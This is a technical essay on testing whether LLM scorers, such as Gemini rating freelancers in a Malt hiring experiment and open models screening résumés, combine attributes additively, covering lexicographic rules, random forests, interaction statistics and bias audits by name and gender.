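Coarse scores complicate such checks because they create ties. Two candidates that both score 7 may have had different scores before rounding, so only strict differences count as evidence.

Searching for the transformation statistically can also mislead. Birnbaum (1982) explains that any ordering that satisfies all the conditions can be rescaled to additivity, whether the scorer adds or multiplies. But he also criticized a rescaling procedure that would remove the interaction from a table that clearly violates independence. A non-significant interaction after rescaling therefore doesn't show that the ordering satisfies the conditions, and one has to check the order itself.

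### Rules without compensation

In a weighted sum, enough strength on some attributes can usually make up for weakness on others. Hillel Einhorn's 1970 work on non-compensatory models dealt with rules that don't allow this. The three standard ones are:

- **Conjunctive:** a candidate must reach a minimum on every attribute.
- **Disjunctive:** a candidate must reach a high level on at least one attribute.
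- **Lexicographic:** the most important attribute decides, the second matters only if there is a tie on the first, and so on.

An additive score can often reproduce the verdicts of conjunctive and disjunctive rules, even though these rules seem incompatible with adding. Suppose a candidate gets one point for each of three minimum levels reached. A pass mark of 3 reproduces a conjunctive rule, and if the three levels are high, a pass mark of 1 reproduces a disjunctive rule. Einhorn approximated the conjunctive rule with a product of powers of the attributes, which becomes a weighted sum in logarithms.

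An additive score can reproduce a lexicographic rule on yes/no attributes without a pass mark. Suppose a recruiter ranks candidates by experience, breaks ties by skills, and breaks any remaining ties by the badge. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same ranking.

| Enough experience | Matching skills | Badge | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 5 |
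| yes | no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

Skills and a badge together are worth 3 points, so they can't make up for missing experience, which is worth 4. In general, each weight must exceed the sum of all smaller ones. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 fail because a candidate with only experience would tie with one who has only skills and a badge.

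A scorer can sort eight candidates lexicographically on three binary attributes and give them scores from 7 down to 0 without adding anything. OLS still fits those scores with coefficients of 4, 2 and 1 and an R² of exactly 1. An additive model can therefore fit a non-compensatory rule perfectly, because compensation depends on the sizes of the weights rather than the form of the equation.

Research on human choices shows the same link. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used LLM agents to propose theories of how people choose between products rated by several experts, and tested them on 250 participants. Each expert had a known validity, a measure of reliability. In one of the two resulting theories, people weight each expert's rating by the expert's validity raised to a power, then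 add the weighted ratings. A power near 0 gives all experts nearly equal weight, while a large power makes the sum behave like take-the-best, a lexicographic rule that follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the options.

The power doesn't have to be very large. If three experts have validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two weaker experts together outweigh the strongest at a power of 1. At a power of 4, the weights are 0.656, 0.410 and 0.240, so the strongest expert narrowly outweighs the other two combined (0.650).

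An additive scorer needs more unequal weights to follow a lexicographic rule as the number of attributes grows. With ten yes/no attributes and whole-number weights, the largest weight must be at least 512 if the smallest is 1. A scorer that gives whole numbers from 0 to 10 also has only 11 scores for the 1,024 possible candidates. It could follow a lexicographic rule when choosing between two candidates, but its scores could not express the whole ranking.

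The published coefficients show how far strengths can offset a weakness in the equation fitted to Gemini's scores. Having 1 year of experience instead of 5 lowers the score by 2.25 points. That is more than the next two largest penalties combined, since having no completed projects and distant skills lowers it by 1.88. Adding a badly chosen daily rate brings that total to 2.40. The equation therefore places a candidate with 5 years of experience and these three weaknesses 0.15 points below an otherwise perfect candidate with 1 year. This predicted gap is smaller than the equation's typical error of 0.4 points, so Gemini itself may rank such a pair either way.

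## Testing additivity with trees and interaction models

Hoffmann and colleagues base their claim that Gemini's scoring is "largely additive in practice" on a small gain in fit: the random forest has an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the regression. To conclude from this small gain that interactions hardly matter, one has to assume that:

- the forest would have found any interactions in Gemini's scores
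- fit on the training data is a fair basis for comparing the two models
- the inputs include every attribute that interacts
- the share of variance is the right measure of how much interactions matter.

OLS left 10% of the variance unexplained, and random variation between runs makes up less than 0.2%. The forest explained about 30% of what OLS had missed, and the typical error fell from about 0.41 points to 0.34. The paper doesn't report how many trees the forest had, how large they were or how the researchers chose these settings.

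### How a forest represents interactions

A decision tree predicts scores by sorting candidates into groups. It first splits all the candidates in two, using the question that most reduces the squared error, such as whether a candidate has at least 5 years of experience. It then splits each group in the same way. The final groups are called leaves, and a candidate's predicted score is the mean score in their leaf. A random forest fits many trees to random samples of the data, often with a random subset of the attributes available at each split, and averages their predictions.

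Trees can represent interactions without the researcher adding a product term, because each branch has its own splits. For the four candidates who scored 8, 7, 6 and 3, a tree can split on experience and then split both groups on skills. The skills penalty is one point in the experienced branch and three points in the other.

However, two attributes on one branch do not prove an interaction, because a tree needs the same splits to fit the additive scores 8, 7, 6 and 5. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) notes that in models built from the branches of trees, an interaction requires a rule that involves several attributes, but such a rule does not prove that there is one. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) tried counting how often two attributes appeared on the same path. On synthetic problems, high counts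 did not correlate well with the true interactions.

### What a forest can miss

Trees are greedy: they choose each split for its immediate reduction in error. Suppose two qualifications are independent, each is held by half of the candidates, and the scorer gives a point to candidates with exactly one. After a split on either qualification, both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the split doesn't reduce the error, although splitting both groups on the other qualification would then make every prediction exact. A tree that stops when no split reduces the error therefore misses the interaction. A tree that keeps growing may find it eventually, but will first split on any attribute that has a slight effect of its own.

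Lou and colleagues describe the same problem for trees fitted to the residuals of an additive model. With the main effects removed, no single split reduces the error, so the first split is random. In hiring scores, most strong interactions probably involve features that also have main effects. Trees tend to split on those features, so a forest of large trees should find the interactions, but small trees may use all their splits on experience and reputation.

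Forests are also inefficient at fitting additive scores. Suppose a score is the sum of two attributes that each take the values 1 to 5 equally often. A tree that splits once on each attribute has four leaves and accounts for 75% of the variance. It needs 25 leaves to fit the scores exactly, whereas a linear regression needs only an intercept and two slopes. For an additive scorer that uses the attributes listed in Malt's paper, a single tree could need 21,600 leaves, compared with 20 coefficients in a regression. Averaging many trees smooths the steps in the predictions but may not remove all of the error.

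*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves a lower bound on the error that a large class of tree algorithms makes on new data when the true function is smooth, additive and depends on a few variables. The bound is much higher than the error of the best methods. The theorem doesn't directly cover forests or categorical attributes, but it shows that poor tuning is not the only cause of trees' weakness on additive functions.

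The forest's gain of 0.03 is therefore a net figure. A forest that gained 0.07 from interactions but lost 0.04 by fitting the main effects badly would also have an R² of 0.93. Malt could measure the loss by training the same forest on the regression's predictions instead of Gemini's scores. An R² of 0.96 would mean that the forest missed 4% of the variance in those predictions. Adding a known interaction to the predictions would then show whether the forest can detect an interaction of that size.

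In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) test for an interaction by fitting one unrestricted model and one that cannot represent that interaction, then comparing their errors on test data. The comparison works only if the restricted model loses nothing except the interaction. Ordinary trees lose more. If a tree may not use attributes A and B on the same branch, and A is more important, the tree tends to split on A first and can then never use B, so its error rises even if A and B don't interact. Sorokina and colleagues therefore add up groups of trees, so that A and B can contribute through different trees. OLS and a random forest differ in much more than their ability to represent interactions, so a difference between their errors may not come from interactions.

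### Training data and missing inputs

Measuring R² on the training data inflates it only slightly for OLS but can inflate it greatly for a random forest. Each row is usually in the training sample of about 63% of the trees. If every row is unique and the trees grow without limit, those trees reproduce the row's score exactly. When the scores are pure noise, the other 37% of the trees predict roughly the mean on average, so the forest's error is about 37% of the score's distance from the mean. The forest's R² on the training data is then about 1 − 0.37², or 0.86, even though the data contain no pattern to learn.

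This bias exaggerates interactions, so correcting for it would strengthen the case that Gemini is additive. But given this bias, the forest's R² of 0.93 is surprisingly low, because Gemini's scores contain almost no noise and a forest that can memorise its training data should fit them almost perfectly.

One possible explanation is that the researchers limited the size of the trees, in which case the forest may have missed interactions. Another is that the inputs didn't distinguish between all the pairs. The paper says the forest had the same inputs as the regression. Those inputs describe the freelancer and the match with the brief, but not, for example, the size of the client's company. Each profile's 16 pairs therefore have at most four different sets of inputs, and the forest must give the same prediction to pairs with the same set.

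If missing inputs are the whole explanation, the forest's result is good evidence for additivity within its inputs. Interactions between those inputs would account for only about 3% of the variance, and the other 7% would come from unrecorded differences between briefs. But some of that 7% could also come from interactions with the missing inputs. In separate regressions, Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini penalised inexperience and off-target rates more when the client was a large company. A forest without company size as an input cannot represent this.

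Malt could test which explanation is right without training another forest, by grouping the pairs with identical inputs and using each group's mean score as the prediction. The R² of these predictions is the highest that any model with those inputs can reach. If it is close to 0.93, the forest captured nearly all the variation that the inputs can explain. If it is close to 1, the forest was too restricted to test for interactions properly.

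### Interactions too small for R²

Even a perfect forest would give little information about interactions that contribute almost nothing to the variance. The 0.071-point interaction between Arabic names and inexperience is one of these, though it reverses the direction of the name's effect. A third of the profiles have 1 year of experience and a third have Arabic names, so the variance of this interaction is 0.071² × (2/9)², or about 0.00025, which is about 0.015% of the variance in scores. The forest's gain of 0.03 is 200 times that share.

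So a gain that rounds to zero at two decimals would be compatible with dozens of such reversals. One can ignore an interaction of this size when forecasting average scores, but has to estimate it directly when auditing whether the scorer treats groups differently.

### Adding interaction terms to the regression

In a factorial experiment, we can test additivity more directly by adding the interactions to the regression. An interaction between two attributes with a and b levels takes (a − 1)(b − 1) products of indicators, so skills and experience, with three levels each, need four. The ten profile attributes listed in Malt's paper give the following totals.

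| Terms | Number of coefficients |
|---|---|
| Main effects | 19 |
| Two-way interactions | 156 |
| Three-way interactions | 730 |
| All terms, including the intercept | 21,600 |

Adding the brief's four attributes brings the model to 23 main effects and 238 two-way interactions, which is still a small regression for 172,800 pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues' subgroup regressions include some of these interactions, but the paper doesn't report the R² of a model with all of them.

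In a complete grid, adding all the two-way terms raises R² by their share of the variance, and this increase needs almost no correction for overfitting. If a judgement were the product of two attributes that each range from 1 to 5, R² would rise from 0.90 to 1. If Malt used only half of the combinations, the estimates of some two-way terms could include the effects of higher-order interactions.

Held-out data become more important as the number of terms grows. A model with every possible interaction fits any set of scores exactly, so its R² on the training data is always 1. To test whether interaction terms improve predictions, the researcher can set aside a fifth of the profiles, fit each model to the rest and compare the models' typical errors, in points, on the held-out profiles. All 16 pairs of a profile should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test set contains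 near-copies of the training data. If the two-way terms reduce the error, the researcher adds the three-way terms and repeats the comparison.

Higher-order interactions can exist even when all the two-way terms are zero. Suppose three attributes are coded as −1 and 1, and the score depends only on their product. Whatever values two of the attributes take, the third makes the product positive half of the time and negative the other half. The main effects and two-way terms are therefore all zero, and the three-way term explains all the variation in the score.

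Sorokina and colleagues mention a property they credit to Giles Hooker, that three attributes can interact jointly only if every pair among them interacts, so one can skip triples that contain a non-interacting pair. The example above is consistent with this property because they count two attributes as interacting if the effect of one depends on the other anywhere, even if the differences cancel out on average, and every pair in the example interacts in this sense. The shortcut is valid for their restricted models but not for regression terms that average over the other attributes.

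### Friedman and Popescu's H statistic

The H statistic measures how strongly two attributes interact, relative to their combined effect. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define it using partial dependence functions. The partial dependence on an attribute is the average prediction when that attribute has a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. For attributes j and k,

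H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Here Fⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both attributes, Fⱼ and Fₖ are the partial dependences on each alone, and all three have a mean of zero. The sums run over the cases in the data. The numerator measures the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain, so H² is 0 if the two attributes don't interact on average.

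In a factorial experiment, these functions are differences between mean scores, and H² is the share of the two attributes' joint variance that comes from their interaction. If a scorer multiplies two attributes rated from 1 to 5, the interaction has a variance of 4 and the joint effect has a variance of 40, so H² is 0.10. Friedman and Popescu plot the square root, H, which would be 0.32 for this scorer.

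Unlike R², H² doesn't change when an unrelated attribute adds variance to the scores. Suppose the scorer adds a third attribute to the product of the first two, which contributes a variance of 360. The additive model's R² rises from 0.90 to 0.99 because the main effects now account for 396 of the total variance of 400. H² for the first two attributes is still 0.10.

But H² can make a negligible interaction look important. If a scorer gives a hundredth of a point to candidates with exactly one of two equally common qualifications, there are no main effects and H² is 1. When only influential interactions matter, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of all predictions instead. They also define a version of H² that measures one attribute's interactions with all the others together, which can detect the three-way product that two-way terms miss.

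H² describes the model that supplies the predictions, so for a forest it includes interactions learned from noise and omits those the forest missed. To estimate how large H would be without real interactions, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its residuals among the cases and add them back to its predictions. They then refit the full model to these artificial data, calculate H and repeat the procedure.

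A test of the method used 5,000 artificial cases with 100 attributes, only eight of which affected the outcome. The method identified the five attributes that interacted. It found no evidence of interactions for the other three that affected the outcome, including one with a strongly curved but additive effect.

The intermediate model is often unnecessary when the scorer is an LLM. Friedman and Popescu note that partial dependence requires only the function's values at chosen points, which a researcher can get by asking the LLM to score more profiles. Malt already has scores for its whole grid and could calculate H² for every pair of attributes from averages of Gemini's scores.

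### Hooker's tests of additive structure

Hooker proposed in 2004 to measure how far a complicated model departs from additivity and to identify the interactions needed to reproduce a given share of its variation. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, turn this idea into a significance test. They choose a grid of test points, take the forest's prediction at each point and calculate

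Dᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ. − F.ⱼ + F̄

Here Fᵢⱼ is the prediction at level i of one attribute and level j of the other, Fᵢ. and F.ⱼ are the averages for those levels, and F̄ is the average of the whole grid. If the two attributes are additive, every D is zero apart from estimation error. The test combines the D values, using their estimated variances and correlations, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. A grid of five daily rates and three levels of experience has 15 points, and the additive model uses 7 parameters, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom for the interaction.

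Mentch and Hooker distinguish total additivity, in which no attributes interact, from partial additivity. A function of three attributes is partially additive if it has the form F₁(x₁, x₃) + F₂(x₂, x₃). The first two attributes then don't interact with each other, but each may interact with the third. A test of partial additivity would be useful for checking whether skills and experience interact with each other when each may also interact with the brief.

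The test assumes that the forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed, which holds only if each tree uses a suitably small random sample. The forest also needs enough trees, because with too few the test can greatly overestimate the variance of the predictions and miss real interactions. A non-significant result therefore rules out only interactions that the test would probably have detected with this forest and this amount of data.

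When the scorer is nearly noise-free and the grid is large, the test is more likely to detect interactions too small to matter. Rounding alone creates small interactions, and with enough data almost any of them becomes statistically significant. The size of D in points is then more informative than the p-value.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

Outside a factorial experiment, a researcher may have many continuous attributes and too little data to estimate every interaction. Lou and colleagues developed GA²M for this case. It extends the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each attribute, with a limited number of two-way interactions:

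g(E[y]) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g sets the scale on which the effects add up, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. Each fᵢ can be drawn as a curve and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. The method first fits the additive curves, then ranks the possible pairs of attributes by how well they explain the residuals. To rank a pair quickly, it makes one cut on each attribute, predicts the mean residual in each of the four resulting regions, and looks for the cuts with the smallest error. It then fits the best pairs in more detail. Explainable boosting machines implement this approach by building the curves and heat maps from many small trees.

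Lou and colleagues compared GAMs, GA²Ms and random forests on ten datasets, holding out a fifth of each for testing. The table below shows the errors on five of the datasets, as a share of the GAM's error.

| Dataset | GAM | GA²M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| California house prices | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Letter | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gisette | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
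| Physics | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On the telecommunications data, adding pairwise terms to the GAM halved the error and made it slightly more accurate than the forest. The model with pairwise terms also beat the forest on Gisette, so a forest's accuracy is not an upper limit on what interactions can explain. On the letter data, the forest was clearly more accurate than the GA²M, which suggests that interactions among three or more attributes matter. On the physics data, neither model improved much on the GAM. This could mean that interactions are weak or that both models failed to learn them.

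The amount of data limits which interactions the ranking can find. In simulations with 10 attributes and a million cases, it usually placed all the interacting pairs first. With 100 attributes, and therefore 4,950 possible pairs, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7 out of 1.

The fitted terms can also mislead even when the predictions are accurate. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, by Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, shows that effects can move between the main terms and the interactions without changing any prediction. For example, the equation 8 − 2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has a skills coefficient of −1, the skills penalty for experienced candidates. Centring the indicators gives an equivalent equation with a skills coefficient of −2, the average penalty. Lengerich and colleagues therefore count as interaction only the variance that the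 main effects cannot represent, and this variance also determines whether an additive model is adequate.

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar decomposition to neural networks. It divides the inputs into a grid, fits main effects and two-way interactions to the network's predictions, and adjusts the terms to keep them consistent with the original model. On synthetic data with known interactions, it recovered the interactions more accurately than a version of SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs. A factorial experiment on an LLM scorer already provides such a grid.

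### Evidence from LLM judges

Freedman and Toni fitted three models for their four-attribute choice problems to test whether a more flexible surrogate predicts LLM choices better than an additive one.

The linear model has one coefficient for each attribute, so a lead of two levels counts twice as much as a lead of one. The stepwise model is also additive but has separate coefficients for leads of one and two levels. The cell-lookup model treats every combination of the four differences as a separate cell, so it can represent any interaction between them. It predicts the probability of choosing the first option as

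p = (k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of training responses in the cell, k is how many of them chose the first option, p₀ is the stepwise model's prediction, and λ determines how strongly the result is pulled towards p₀.

| Surrogate | Held-out choices predicted | Held-out negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80.39% | 1.2068 |
| Stepwise additive | 80.45% | 1.1951 |
| Cell lookup | 80.56% | 1.2035 |

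The negative log-likelihood is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices that occurred. It is more sensitive than the share of correct predictions, which changes only if a probability crosses 50%. Allowing unequal steps improved the negative log-likelihood a little, but also allowing interactions made it slightly worse. However, the cell-lookup model correctly predicted about 30 more of the 28,800 choices than the stepwise model, a difference of 0.11 percentage points.

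These results make it unlikely that strong interactions between the four differences determined a large share of the choices. They are weaker evidence against moderate interactions, because the cell-lookup model has little data for each cell. There are 464 possible cells in which each option leads on at least one attribute, but only 400 training problems. A cell with one training problem has six responses. If λ is 20, those responses get a weight of 6/26, or 23%, and the additive prediction gets the rest. For a cell without training data, the model uses the additive prediction alone.

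All three surrogates also use only the differences between the options, so they treat medium against low safety the same as high against medium. If an LLM rejects any option with low safety but hardly distinguishes between medium and high, none of the three can represent this rule, so comparing them can't reveal it.

A second study, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), tested whether LLM judges' scores combine additively. Ten LLM judges scored answers on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and creativity. Another LLM rated the same answers in the role of various people, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The researchers then predicted these ratings from the ten scores, using either a GAM or a small neural network, which can represent interactions. They tuned both models' settings, trained them on 80% of the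 2,000 examples and tested them on the other 20%.

| Rating to predict | GAM, R² | Neural network, R² |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen persona per answer | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Mean of all 14 personas | 0.695 | 0.690 |

The network was ahead by 0.003 in one comparison and behind by 0.005 in the other. With only 400 test examples, such differences could easily be due to chance. These comparisons are fairer than Malt's because the researchers tuned both models and used held-out data. The results make strong interactions between the ten scores unlikely, but a network trained on 1,600 examples might miss weaker ones.

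The additive pattern also doesn't show how the LLM playing the personas reached its ratings, because it read the answers rather than the judges' scores. Even for the mean ratings, about 30% of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it may come from features of the text that the ten scores don't capture. Neither model could detect any interactions between those features and truthfulness or clarity.

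### A procedure for testing a scorer

For an LLM scorer and a factorial set of profiles, a reasonable test of additivity has five steps:

1. Estimate the noise ceiling from repeated runs on a sample of profiles.
2. Fit an additive regression with a separate indicator for each level. Include every attribute that varied, including those of the job description.
3. Add all two-way terms, then three-way terms, and compare the typical errors in points on held-out profiles.
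4. If a gap to the noise ceiling remains, tune a forest or boosted trees on part of the training data and test them on the same held-out profiles. Train the same model on artificial scores too, once without interactions and once with a known one, to see what it can detect.
5. List the largest interactions in points and check whether any of them reverse the direction of an effect, even if they add almost nothing to R².

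## Where additivity fails in practice

An interaction can add almost nothing to R² and still determine a candidate's outcome. Job requirements are the most obvious example, since a missing licence or work permit should rule a person out however good the rest of the résumé is.

### A veto that barely lowers R²

Suppose 5% of candidates have no work permit, and a scorer gives each of them 0 regardless of their other attributes. It scores everyone else with an additive rule, and those scores have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, the same as Malt's. Having a permit is independent of the other attributes, and the regression includes an indicator for it. The mean score across all candidates is 0.95 × 6.5 = 6.175, and the variance splits as follows.

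| Source | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of the permit | 0.05 × 0.95 × 6.5² | 2.007 |
| Main effects of the other attributes | 0.95² × 1.3² | 1.525 |
| Interactions | 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.3² | 0.080 |
| Total | | 3.612 |

The main effects account for 3.532 of the 3.612 total variation, so R² is 0.978. This is well above the 0.90 in the Malt experiment, even though no amount of strength can make up for a missing permit.

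If A is the score a candidate would get with a permit, the regression predicts 6.5 + 0.95(A − 6.5) for candidates who have one and 0.95(A − 6.5) for those who don't.

| Score with a permit | Actual score without one | Predicted score without one |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.9 | 0 | −2.5 |

The predictions for candidates without a permit are right on average but wrong for nearly every individual. These candidates make up 5% of the total and account for 95% of the squared error.

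A shortlist based on the predictions would be barely affected, because the equation also predicts roughly 3.1 for an eligible candidate who scores a 3. Advice based on the coefficients would be less reliable. If better skills raise an eligible candidate's score by 1 point, the regression estimates a gain of 0.95 for everyone, but a candidate without a permit gains nothing by improving their skills.

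For a share p of vetoed candidates, and a mean μ and standard deviation σ among the rest,

R² = 1 − pσ² / (σ² + pμ²)

Even if half of the candidates lacked a permit, R² would be 0.963, and it would be at least 0.96 whatever share lacked one. The eligible candidates' mean is five standard deviations above zero, so the permit's main effect is much larger than the interactions. R² is low only if the researcher forgets to record the permit, which drops it to 0.42.

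A researcher who suspects a veto can fit the regression separately to the candidates who have the disqualifying level. Under a veto, all the other coefficients in that group are zero. This result doesn't show how the scorer reached its scores, because an additive penalty of 10 points, with negative scores raised to 0, would produce the same ones.

### Résumés with missing requirements

The résumé audit *Can AI Judge You?* tested whether models react to a missing requirement. The researchers wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs, with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They then picked three required and three preferred qualifications per job, and removed the required ones or added the preferred ones singly, in pairs and all together. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés. Four open-weight models evaluated each résumé 20 times, for a total of 16,800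 evaluations.

The table shows the number of jobs (out of 14) where the removals lowered the mean score out of 100, and the number where they made the model shortlist the candidate less often.

| Model | Lower score, one removed | Lower score, three removed | Fewer shortlistings, one removed | Fewer shortlistings, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
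| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 11 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 14 | 10 | 11 |

Scores fell in almost every case, but the decisions often stayed the same. For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax lowered its mean score from 72.0 to 59.5 when all three requirements were missing, yet still shortlisted the candidate every time. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS came closest to treating the requirements as mandatory, and Nemotron hardly did so at all. The counts cannot show an effect for jobs where a model already rejected the baseline résumé, because removing qualifications could not make it shortlist the candidate less often.

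The fitted weights also suggest that the models trade requirements off against each other. For a mid-level backend engineer, removing evidence of database skills lowered GPT-OSS's fitted score by 19.55 points, but removing automated testing lowered it by only 3.68, although the job required both. With DeepSeek, removing automated testing raised the fitted score by 1.96 points. With MiniMax, removing it lowered the score by 1.73 points, while adding experience with caching, which was only preferred, raised it by 4.29. By these weights, a candidate could more than make up for a missing requirement with a preferred skill. The audit can't confirm this directly, because no résumé combined a removal with an addition, as a test of whether a missing requirement acts as a veto would need.

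The regression included terms for pairs and triples of changes, but their coefficients were shared across all jobs and models, and the paper doesn't report them. If the two backend examples describe the same job, they allow a rough check for MiniMax. Its penalties for removing each of the three qualifications separately add up to 11.2 points, and removing all three together lowered the score by 12.5. MiniMax's scoring was therefore close to additive here, although the job description called for a non-additive rule.

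Some of the leniency may come from models failing to detect that a qualification was missing. When the researchers asked about each qualification separately, MiniMax detected the removals only 26% of the time, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. Human experts didn't always see a difference either, judging the altered résumé in the expected direction in about 80% of 186 comparisons, which also included résumés with added qualifications.

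The researchers also looked for the score that best separated each model's shortlisted candidates from its rejected ones. For Nemotron, a pass mark of 56 had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of shortlistings and rejections it reproduced) of 98.7%. Nemotron's decisions were almost exactly what a pass mark on the total score would give, so a candidate who lacked a requirement could still be shortlisted by scoring well elsewhere. The best pass marks for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, both 73, reached only 78% and 80%. These two models may have rejected candidates for missing a requirement, but the lower accuracy could also come from different pass marks for different jobs.

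### Enforcing the rule outside the model

An employer who wants a veto can apply it in ordinary software after the model has judged each qualification. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. Before seeing any answers, an LLM translates a written rubric into a graph. At some nodes, a model judges a single criterion. Other nodes combine these judgements by fixed rules, including gates that cap a score, mask it or veto the candidate. If a safety failure triggers a cap, for example, the answer cannot score above that cap, however factually accurate it is.

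To isolate the effect of the combining rules, Chen and colleagues combined the same criterion judgements with either a flat weighted rule or the graph, and compared the results with reference scores from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Exact match, weighted | Exact match, graph | Within 1 point, weighted | Within 1 point, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.3% | 50.1% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
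| HelpSteer2 | 40.5% | 43.8% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| BiGGen | 41.9% | 44.5% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| SummEval Relevance | 33.0% | 33.3% | 85.7% | 86.8% |

The graph matched the reference score more often than the weighted rule did on all four datasets, though the gain on SummEval was tiny. On HelpSteer2 and BiGGen, the weighted rule was more often within one point of the reference score. The experiment doesn't show that vetoes and caps produced the gains, because the graph also used other operations and its own conversion to the final scale.

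With this method, the employer can read the combining rule in the graph instead of inferring it from scores, but someone still has to check that the rule matches the rubric. An automatic validator tests only whether the graph can run, so the translating LLM could turn a requirement into just another weight without the validator detecting it. A gate also depends on the judgement that triggers it. If a model detects a missing qualification only 26% of the time, as MiniMax did, most unqualified candidates will pass through the gate.

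### Names, education and briefs in the Malt experiment

The average effect of an Arabic name is near zero (+0.001) because positive and negative effects offset each other, and Hoffmann and colleagues' subgroup regressions show where these effects come from. In the table below, the baseline is the effect for a candidate who matches the brief perfectly, and the other rows show how each weakness changes that effect. Multiplying each term by the share of pairs it applies to gives its contribution to the average.

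| Term | Points | Share of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.026 | all | −0.026 |
| 1 year of experience | +0.071 | 1/3 | +0.024 |
| Distant skills | +0.019 | 1/3 | +0.006 |
| Prefers remote work, brief requires on-site | +0.029 | 1/4 | +0.007 |
| Rate €100 below the offer | +0.033 | 1/5 | +0.007 |
| Five projects, no badge | −0.039 | 1/5 | −0.008 |
| No projects | −0.068 | 1/5 | −0.014 |
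| Sum | | | −0.004 |

The sum is close to the published average, and the terms the paper gives no figures for can account for the difference. Gemini was more lenient towards candidates with Arabic names if they were inexperienced, but harsher if they had a weak reputation on the platform. An Arabic name lowered the score of an otherwise perfect candidate with no completed projects by 0.094 points. If the candidate also had only 1 year of experience, the penalty shrank to 0.023 points.

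The paper concludes that minority candidates suffer more from weak signals, such as lower reputation or a partial skill match. For Arabic names, this is true of reputation, but the published figure for distant skills is in the opposite direction.

For women, the baseline difference was close to zero. Gemini was stricter with them about experience in the client's industry and about low rates, and more lenient about high rates, short experience and a bachelor's degree. The penalty for a bachelor's degree was 0.043 smaller when there was also a remote-work mismatch, and about 0.015 larger when skills were unsuitable. It was also smaller when experience was short. The penalty was 0.011 larger for Arabic names and 0.014 smaller for women.

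All these effects are tiny next to the equation's typical error of 0.4 points. Some are more noticeable in relative terms. For example, the penalty for having five projects but no badge was an eighth larger for Arabic names. Individual scores can also change by much more than the average. If Gemini gives whole-number scores, an average penalty of 0.03 means that in every 1,000 candidates, about 30 more lose a full point than gain one. A full point is more than the average penalty for distant skills.

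The number of tests also calls for caution. The attributes in the main regression allow 17 interactions for women, 17 for Arabic names and 18 for a bachelor's degree. If none of these 52 interactions existed, two or three would still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Random variation between runs is too small to explain the estimates, but other names, briefs or wordings might give different estimates.

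Differences of a few hundredths of a point are too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' claim that Gemini applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. The estimates are still a good reason to run a larger experiment with many names per group, and to look at reputation first.

The weights also varied with the brief. Gemini was stricter about working arrangements, experience and rates when the client was large. For remote contracts, it gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation, perhaps because a client can't supervise a remote freelancer directly. For full-time contracts, it penalised inexperience more but a preference for remote work less. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

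Many of these interactions are reasonable, since a good recruiter also adjusts to the job. The slightly lower ratings that women and candidates with Arabic names received for remote contracts would be hard to defend on those grounds. A test of additivity doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of interaction, so someone has to judge separately which ones a scorer should have.

### Emotion and remorse in simulated juries

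Two cues can also affect a judgement together when neither affects it alone. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 LLMs play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors, ranging from conservative to liberal, who chose a verdict with and without a statement by the defendant. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 to 15. The outcome was how much the statement reduced the severity of the verdict, so a positive effect helps the defendant.

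The first regression was additive:

reduction = α + β₁z(p) + β₂z(q) + β₃z(M)

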